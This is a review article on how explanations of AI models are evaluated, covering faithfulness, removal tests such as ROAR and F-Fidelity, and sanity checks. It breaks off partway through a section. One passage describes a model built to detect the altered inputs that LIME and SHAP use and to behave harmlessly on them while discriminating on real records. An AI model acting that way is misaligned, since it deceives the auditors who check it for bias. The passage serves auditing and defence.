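# How explanations of AI models are assessed, and how claims about model internals are validated

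## What it means to assess an explanation of an AI model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain why an AI model gave a particular output, or what the model's internal parts do. Such explanations are needed because nobody writes down how a modern model should reason. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design a training process, the model acquires its abilities from data, and in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. An explanation attempts to fill that gap, but it can be wrong. Assessing one means gathering evidence on whether it matches what the model does and whether it helps anyone.

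Researchers have often skipped assessing the explanation methods they introduce. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new explanation method. In a third of them, the researchers offered only individual examples that looked convincing, and in a fifth they tested the method with users.

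### What a network computes and what explanations describe

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or numerical codes for the words of a sentence. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, go into the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as 0.9 for "bird" and 0.04 for "aeroplane". In a language model, the possible answers are next words. Anyone with access to the model can read every weight and activation, but there may be billions of them and they have no labels.

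Some explanations concern only a model's inputs and outputs. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output, positive if that part raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For a photograph, the numbers form a heatmap, or saliency map, that colours the most influential regions. One popular family of methods calculates the numbers using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. For a refused loan, the explanation might be that the model would have approved the application if the applicant's income had been £3,000 higher. This doesn't show how much income mattered to the decision. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, warn that readers may wrongly infer a feature's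 importance from its appearance in such an explanation.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make claims about a network's internals. The obvious unit to describe is the neuron, a single position in a layer with its own activation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so "the neuron for dogs" is usually too simple a description. One alternative is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to detect a concept researchers chose beforehand, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Another alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, a practice that has done poorly in some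 tests.

Researchers who propose a circuit make a larger claim, that a certain subset of components and connections carries out a particular task. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. People would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

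Language models can also produce self-explanations, which are written accounts of why they answered as they did. These are the easiest explanations to obtain and read. However, they are more text generated by the same model, and their fluency is not evidence that they describe the computation behind the answer.

Sharkey and colleagues divide work on model internals into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. If the test fails, either the division or the description needs revision. Testing is the least settled step. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems.

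### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation of an AI model can be good in at least three senses. It is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does and why. It is plausible if people find it convincing. It is useful if someone does a task better with it than without it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers do harm by confusing the first two. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

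Each property can occur without the others. If developers train a separate text generator on explanations written by people and attach it to a classifier, its output will sound sensible because it imitates those explanations, but nothing makes it reflect the classifier's computation. A faithful explanation can also seem wrong. Some image models have learned to recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A faithful heatmap for such a model would highlight the fingers, and a viewer might well think the heatmap was wrong.

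An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a constructed example. A system highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve even though every explanation they saw was false. The example is artificial, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whatever the model's actual reasons.

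People's ratings therefore cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, if the raters already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Raters can only report whether it convinces them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade people to accept a prediction whether or not it is right.

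There is some evidence that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the plausibility of language models' self-explanations, as graded by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on activation patching, which replaces a model's internal activations with those from another input. The sample was small. Larger models also tended to write better explanations generally, so the correlation may reflect overall ability, and it gives little assurance that any single convincing explanation is faithful.

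### Why a heatmap that looks right proves nothing

Another weakness of visual inspection is that it tests the model and the explanation at once. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph "bird" and a heatmap meant to show which regions led to the label. The model's logic may be sound or flawed, and the heatmap may or may not reflect that logic faithfully.

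| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | The heatmap covers the bird. The viewer trusts the model, rightly. | The heatmap misses the bird. The viewer distrusts a model that works. |
| **Flawed model** | The heatmap misses the bird. The viewer cannot tell whether the model or the heatmap is at fault. | The heatmap covers the bird. The viewer trusts a model that deserves no trust. |

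A viewer can see the same heatmap on the bird in two opposite situations. Judging it by appearance leads to the right conclusion only in the top left cell.

If anything, the table overstates how reliable inspection is, because an unfaithful method can also produce a bird-shaped heatmap for a sound model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog, and the two look essentially the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture's edges are the same whichever label is being explained. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label can look the same.

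### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the most widely used classification of tests, which sorts them by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation by having real users do a real task with it. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researchers count errors found or mistakes avoided. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest human-written explanations as a baseline. Such experiments are expensive, and experts' time is scarce.

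Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with lay people on a simplified version of the real task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what change to the input would alter the model's output. They might also use an input and an explanation to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This last task is called forward simulation, and it measures simulatability.

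Functionally-grounded evaluation requires no experiments with people. The researcher computes a formal measure as a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They left open the problem of which proxies track success in which applications.

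Ranking the levels with real users on top is fair for usefulness but not for faithfulness, because users can do better with explanations that are false throughout, as in the example of the highlighted commas. Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues add that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people already expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the network more closely. Most tests of faithfulness therefore belong to the level without people, where the researcher compares the explanation with the model directly.

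### Checklists of desirable properties

Later reviews break explanation quality into finer parts. Nauta and colleagues propose twelve, known as the Co-12 properties because each name begins with "Co". Six concern content:

- correctness, meaning faithfulness to the model
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers
- consistency, so that identical inputs get identical explanations
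- continuity, so that similar inputs get similar ones
- contrastivity, or how well the explanation separates this output from the alternatives
- covariate complexity, or whether people can understand the terms it uses

Compactness, composition and confidence concern how an explanation is presented. Compactness is its size, composition is its format, and confidence is any information it includes about probability. The remaining properties concern the user. Context is the explanation's relevance to the user's needs, coherence (or plausibility) is its agreement with prior beliefs, and controllability is the user's ability to influence it.

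The VXAI review, which Dembinsky and colleagues published in January 2026, covers only tests that need no human participants. They included 362 publications that had introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted more than 400 metrics into 41 groups. They use seven desired properties:

- **Parsimony:** the explanation is concise.
- **Plausibility:** it agrees with human expectations.
- **Coverage:** the method yields an explanation for every case.
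- **Fidelity:** the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.
- **Continuity:** similar cases receive similar explanations.
- **Consistency:** repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation.
- **Efficiency:** the method is quick to compute and works with many kinds of model.

The two lists differ on completeness and consistency. Nauta and colleagues separate correctness from completeness, while Dembinsky and colleagues merge them into fidelity, arguing that leaving out a key feature misrepresents the model as much as adding a false one. On consistency, Nauta and colleagues say that two models with identical outputs should receive identical explanations, at least from methods that see only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this as a general requirement, because two models can reach the same answers by different reasoning. This later view fits the goal of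 faithfulness better, because a faithful explanation should differ when the reasoning does.

An explanation can satisfy one property and still be uninformative. A heatmap that highlights the whole image leaves nothing out, but it doesn't show which parts mattered. A method that names the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent but just as unhelpful. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore put fidelity first, as the foundation for the other properties, followed by consistency and continuity. They place parsimony and plausibility later because these make an explanation easier to understand but don't show that it is reliable.

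Research effort partly matches that order. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 18 address fidelity directly and three do so in part, while 12 address plausibility. But the number of metrics for a property is a poor guide to how well it can be measured. Few metrics have a threshold that separates good scores from bad. The group with the most publications, 119, compares explanations with a supposed correct answer, which in some tests is what human annotators marked as important. Such tests measure plausibility, as Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may not use the evidence a person would.

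Coverage is also uneven across kinds of explanation. The review found 25 groups of metrics that can be applied to feature attributions, but only two that published work has used on natural-language explanations, and it has no separate category for circuits.

Other researchers object that the checklists neglect people. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where one speaker had counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. The participants found that the taxonomy they started from lacked or poorly defined factors such as trust, mental effort and how well person and machine perform together. They also wanted researchers to ask users how well they understand the model and then test that understanding, because the two results may differ.

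### Models that are their own explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because a reader can understand them directly. Examples are a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a points-based scoring sheet. In the notation of Nauta and colleagues, where f is the model and e is the explanation, these models have e = f, so the explanation is faithful by construction.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original model. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so an explanation needed alongside the original must be wrong for some inputs. Even when their outputs agree, the two models may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation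 ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Rudin adds that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation of a complex model loses information, but conclude that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, and decide whether that is enough. This approach seems better when no simple model performs well. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Many researchers thought that attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each word, inherently explained its outputs, until experiments cast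 doubt on this.

Some designs are only partly transparent. Part-prototype models classify a photograph by comparing patches of it with typical parts learned in training, such as a certain kind of wing. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, consider the reasoning from parts to label correct by design. The pictures that show users what each part looks like are not guaranteed to be correct, because the model compares internal activations, which a separate procedure turns into image patches.

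People may not understand a model even when they can see all of its workings. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which participants used explanations to predict an image model's output. With a part-prototype model called ProtoTree, participants predicted correctly in 43% of cases when the model was right and 33% when it was wrong, no better than with an ordinary heatmap method. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. People could predict the outputs of a small, visible model more easily, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people faithful explanations of simple models, and the formats that participants understood best were also the ones that led them to infer things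 the explanations did not show.

Concept-bottleneck models are an exception to faithfulness by construction. A model that identifies birds, for example, first scores an image for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one, and see how the prediction changes. But a score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and during training the model can learn to encode extra information in its exact value, which is called information leakage.

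*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model scores a biopsy on concepts such as tumour grade, then uses those scores to recommend a cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode clues about spread in its score for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. Formally, leakage about the task occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the final label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Scores can also leak information about other concepts.

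*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the fault to the usual training objective, which rewards a score for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model whose list lacks "scales", for example, will be worse at classifying reptiles. A model that leaks can stay accurate and still respond properly to corrections if its training includes cases with all the concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that users cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning from the concept scores, but holds that this is true of any model with an incomplete list. That last point is doubtful for models that round each score to yes or no before the second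 stage, because their labels depend only on values that the user can see. For these models, an incomplete list lowers accuracy instead.

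## Tests that remove or change parts of the input

Most models are too complex to serve as their own explanation, so researchers have to compare explanations with what the model does. They most often do this by removing part of the input. Deleting a word or a patch of pixels should change the model's output a lot if the feature attribution gave it a high score, and only a little if the score was low. This test is attractive because it needs no ground truth.

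Researchers have built many measures on this idea, and a very small model is enough to show how they work. It has three input features, and its score is

s(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2·x₃

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.2. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the score, because the other is still 1 and the maximum stays the same. Removing both lowers the score to 0.2. Real models can have the same redundancy, for instance when either of two words in a film review is enough for the model to classify it as positive.

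### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations only name a set of important features, called a rationale, without giving each one a number. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for rationales in 2020. For a rationale R,

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the model's score stays high when only the rationale's features are kept, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls when those features are removed.

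| Rationale | Score with only R kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with R removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x₁} | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| {x₃} | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| {x₁, x₂} | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

{x₁} does better than {x₃} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. x₁ is nearly enough to produce the score by itself, but the model can do without it as long as x₂ is present. x₃ adds only a little, but no other feature can replace it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such conflicts to an ambiguity in rationales. A reader can take a rationale to mean that the output depends on these features, or that these features suffice for it. Whoever runs the test has to decide which meaning matters for their purpose.

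The pair {x₁, x₂} does well on both measures, but it is also larger. A rationale containing every feature would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1.2 but explain nothing. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of the same size. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their measures over several sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

### Deletion and insertion curves

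Attributions that give every feature a number also put the features in order. To compute a deletion curve, a researcher removes the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score at each step. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. If there are d features and Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked, the average heights of the curves are

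deletion = 1/(d+1) · Σₖ s(x with Sₖ removed)

insertion = 1/(d+1) · Σₖ s(x with only Sₖ kept)

where k runs from 0 to d. Low deletion and high insertion count as good. A close relative called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drops in score instead of the scores. In their main experiments with it, Samek and colleagues replaced image regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values.

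In the small model, deleting inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ produces scores of 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0. Their average is 0.65, the best possible on deletion, where lower is better. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ averages 0.85, the worst possible. But on insertion, where higher is better, x₁, x₃, x₂ is the best possible order, with an average of 0.85 against 0.8 for x₁, x₂, x₃. The tests disagree because a good deletion order has to remove both x₁ and x₂ early, while a good insertion order leaves x₂ until last, since restoring it adds nothing once x₁ is back in the input.

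### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests the numbers themselves. Let φ be the attribution and I the amount subtracted from each feature. Multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding up the results, written I·φ, gives a prediction of how far the score will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

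infidelity = E[(I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

The average E runs over whatever changes I the tester has chosen to try.

Two possible attributions for the small model are (0, 0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the second of which gives the Shapley values for this input. If the tester removes features one at a time, the true drops are 0, 0 and 0.2. The first attribution predicts these exactly, while the second has a mean squared error of 0.167. If the tester removes x₁ and x₂ together, the true drop is 1. The first attribution predicts no drop, an error of 1, while the second correctly predicts a drop of 1.

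Faithfulness correlation, a related measure, is the correlation between predicted and actual drops across all sets of features of a fixed size. With single features, (0, 0, 0.2) gets +1 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) gets −1. With pairs of features, the first gets −1 and the second gets +1.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, for any fixed choice of changes, a least-squares formula gives the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity. The choice of changes therefore determines which kind of attribution has the lowest infidelity. Low infidelity is good evidence that an attribution predicts the effect of changes like the ones tested, but weak evidence that it predicts the effect of others. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) sensibly presents its faithfulness scores as results for one way of altering images, not as general guarantees.

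### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

All these measures assume that setting a feature to 0 removes it. This is true of the small model by definition, but in a photograph 0 usually means black, and ordinary training photographs don't have blacked-out patches. A network's score may therefore fall because the patches hide evidence, or because the picture is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and the main objection to removal tests is that they rely on them.

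Removing pixels can greatly lower a model's accuracy because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network labelled 76.68% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to label the images, and most of the original drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with altered images.

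The value that replaces the removed features can also add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat doesn't remove any of its blackness, and may make the model more confident.

In *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), the ranking of attribution methods by deletion score depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. The paper compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, filling the gaps with a single colour, noise, shuffled pixels and several other replacements.

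They also proved that the problem arises even for linear models, s(x) = w·x + b. Setting feature i to 0 changes the score by its weight times its value, wᵢ·xᵢ, so the test favours attributions that rank features by that product. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by the weight times the noise, so the test favours attributions that rank features by weight alone. Suppose two features have weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 3. Setting each to 0 changes the score by 2 and 3, which makes the second feature more important. Adding noise makes the first more important because its weight is larger.

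Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because the test rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of filling, and on average 80% of the score built up while the image was still unlike the network's training images. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly similar to the training images. Deletion is therefore the better test for images, provided that researchers report results for several fillings.

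### Removing features and retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the gaps familiar by training on them. Their procedure, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
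3. Train five new networks from scratch on each version.
4. Measure their accuracy on test images that have the same share of pixels missing.

The more steeply accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. The researchers first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with all the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and only the informative ones were left.

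They then tested 18 methods on three image datasets, comparing them with a random ranking and a filter that marks the edges in a picture, neither of which depends on the model. Three widely used methods did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. These were the plain gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, and two more elaborate methods that also start from gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not solve the problem. But squaring the attributions before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), produced rankings far better than random.

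One objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained networks rather than the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is a reasonable defence of a good ROAR score, but a faithful explanation can still get a bad one. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explanation correctly highlights the snow. ROAR removes the snow, the new network learns to recognise the dog, and accuracy barely drops, so the explanation scores poorly.

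In the small model, too, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, a retrained model loses no accuracy when x₁ is removed, even if the original model used only x₁. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy can hold up until every copy of a redundant feature is gone, so they test several levels of removal. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. That seems right, and it makes ROAR a poor choice for auditing a particular model.

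Retraining can also make a good attribution method score badly. If the method cuts a bird-shaped hole out of every picture of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise birds by the holes. Accuracy then stays high even though the method found the right pixels.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another flaw in ROAR, a bias in favour of blurry attribution maps. They processed finished maps without using the model or the data. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that this cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the improvement to the bias, which they found on three image datasets and also in ROAD, a variant of the benchmark. This weakens the 2018 ranking of methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other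 methods removed scattered pixels, so the bias may account for part of the success of those two methods.

### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

A compromise is to train the original network a little further on inputs with gaps. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this for text, masking randomly chosen words in half of each batch of examples. A statistical check then confirms that inputs masked according to an explanation resemble those the model was trained on.

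*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to images and sensor readings as well as text. The method fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction β of each input. Because the removed parts don't depend on any explanation, the network cannot learn to infer an answer from the shape of the gaps. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every explanation, whereas ROAR requires new networks for each.

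The researchers also remove only a random share α of the s top-ranked features, rather than all of them, and never more than the fraction β of an input's features that was removed during fine-tuning. For an input with n features, they remove about min(α·s, β·n). The score is the accuracy on intact inputs minus the average accuracy after these removals, and a high score means that the top-ranked features matter. A second score is calculated the same way for the low-ranked features and should be low.

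To check the tests, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose order of quality they already knew. They took attributions from established methods and added more and more random noise, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. Then they looked at whether each test recovered the right order. The table gives their results for removing top-ranked features on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. A value of −1 means that the test recovered the order perfectly, and +1 means that it reversed the order.

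| Test | Noisy versions of SmoothGrad-Squared | Noisy versions of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal without fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

With Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps, ROAR almost always gave the noisier explanation the better score. F-Fidelity was the most accurate, though it made some errors. On Tiny ImageNet, another image dataset, F-Fidelity ranked the explanations by noise level in exactly the right order for both explanation methods. On short film-review sentences, plain removal was just as accurate, so F-Fidelity's correction seems to matter more for images than for text.

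This is the most convincing evidence for any of the removal tests, because it measures whether the test gives correct answers. But if the attribution was unfaithful to begin with, adding noise wouldn't necessarily make it worse. Fine-tuning also changes the network somewhat, and training on inputs with missing parts could lead it to use features that the original network ignored. A good F-Fidelity score is therefore evidence about the fine-tuned network, which is similar to the original but not identical.

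### More realistic replacements

Other researchers leave the network unchanged and look for a better way to fill in the removed parts of an image. Picard and colleagues adjusted a picture until all the activations entering the network's last layer were as near to zero as possible, making it blank to the network, though not to a person. Filling gaps with this picture removed more evidence than standard fillings did, while keeping the images closer to those the network was trained on. Each network needs its own blank picture, and this method may not find the best one.

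Filling the gaps with an image generator is a more obvious approach, but Picard and colleagues object that the generator can put the evidence back. If a network recognises huskies by snow and the tester removes the snow, a good generator will fill the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene.

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent this in a test called FUD. They keep the features that an attribution ranks highest and fill in the rest with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Once the picture is fairly realistic, they also steer it away from the class the network predicted, so that the new parts add no evidence for that class. If the attribution is good, the kept features should be enough for the network to remain confident in its prediction.

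The researchers tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet images with 11 attribution methods. An automatic detector of unfamiliar images scored 0.90 on pictures from ordinary insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on pictures from FUD, where 0.5 is chance. Model confidence also fell more smoothly with FUD as the researchers removed features. FUD takes a few seconds of computing per image at each step.

FUD has the advantage of testing the original model. But its main experiments test how realistic the pictures are and how smooth the curves are, and a wrong ranking could also do well on both. The steering is another concern because it uses the network's own gradients to lower the network's confidence. Zhu and colleagues avoid testing low-ranked features because they expect the steering to distort the results. A trial with explanations of known quality, like the one for F-Fidelity, would be more persuasive.

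Testing explanations of language models is also difficult because attribution methods differ in how widely they spread their scores. When a test removes each word to a degree set by its score, it removes more of the text for an explanation that gives many words high scores, and this affects the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the amount of information each explanation is expected to remove. Basu and Chakraborty, in *ICE*, compare each explanation with matched random ones, use several kinds of alteration, and report confidence intervals. Both precautions need little computation compared with retraining, and they guard against mistaking the size of an alteration for the quality of an explanation.

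### Stability tests and models built to deceive

Another family of tests changes the input slightly and looks at the explanation instead of the output. These stability tests check for continuity, the requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations. A standard measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution φ that any small change δ to the input can cause:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

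Lower max-sensitivity means a more stable explanation. Averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that under certain conditions this does not increase its infidelity.

Passing this test shows that trivial changes to the input won't overturn the explanation, which matters to anyone who relies on it. It doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because an explanation that never changes would also pass. A faithful explanation can also fail if the model switches from one feature to another. In the small model, the gradient at (1.01, 1, 1) is (1, 0, 0.2), because x₁ is slightly larger than x₂ and sets the maximum. At (1, 1.01, 1), x₂ sets the maximum and the gradient is (0, 1, 0.2). The two explanations are very different although the inputs are almost identical, but both correctly describe how the model responds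 to small changes.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticises stability tests for assuming that inputs which look alike to people, or are numerically close, are also alike to the model. It proposes judging similarity by the model's outputs instead. This removes one arbitrary assumption, but a model can reach the same output for different reasons, as in the example above, where both inputs score 1.21.

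The models discussed so far were not designed to produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could build one that fools LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, also runs the model on altered copies. Slack and colleagues exploited the fact that many of these copies look unlike real data.

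*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes a model that combined a classifier that discriminated on a sensitive attribute such as race, a harmless classifier, and a detector that told real records from altered ones. The model used the discriminatory classifier for real people and the harmless one for altered copies. Because LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies, their attributions described the harmless classifier and could hide the role of race. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, cite this work as evidence that explanations produced after training can be manipulated. They warn that tests of explanations can be manipulated too, because evaluators can adjust the settings until a favoured method wins.

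A removal test that uses unrealistic inputs could fail in the same way as LIME and SHAP, and confirm the false explanation. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment needs altered inputs that the detector cannot tell from real ones, so realistic replacements may be worth the extra effort in that case.

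## Tests against randomised models and random baselines

Tests of explanations need a control because a method may produce explanations that look just as good for a network that has learned nothing. If it does, its explanations are not evidence of what a trained network has learned. Researchers create controls by giving a network random weights, training it on shuffled labels, or fixing part of the explanation method at random values. These controls leave the inputs unchanged, which avoids the main problem with removal tests.

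### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to heatmaps for image classifiers. They point out that an edge detector produces images much like some saliency maps, although it uses neither a model nor training data. Their main test works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image for the trained network.
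2. Replace the weights of the network's last layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A saliency map that depends on what a network learned should change a great deal when the network's weights are randomised. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. In a separate test, the paper shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until the network got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. If a method's maps of CT scans stayed the same after a network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the maps could not have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

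The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was randomised. Guided Backprop modifies the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those pictures by Grad-CAM's coarser map.

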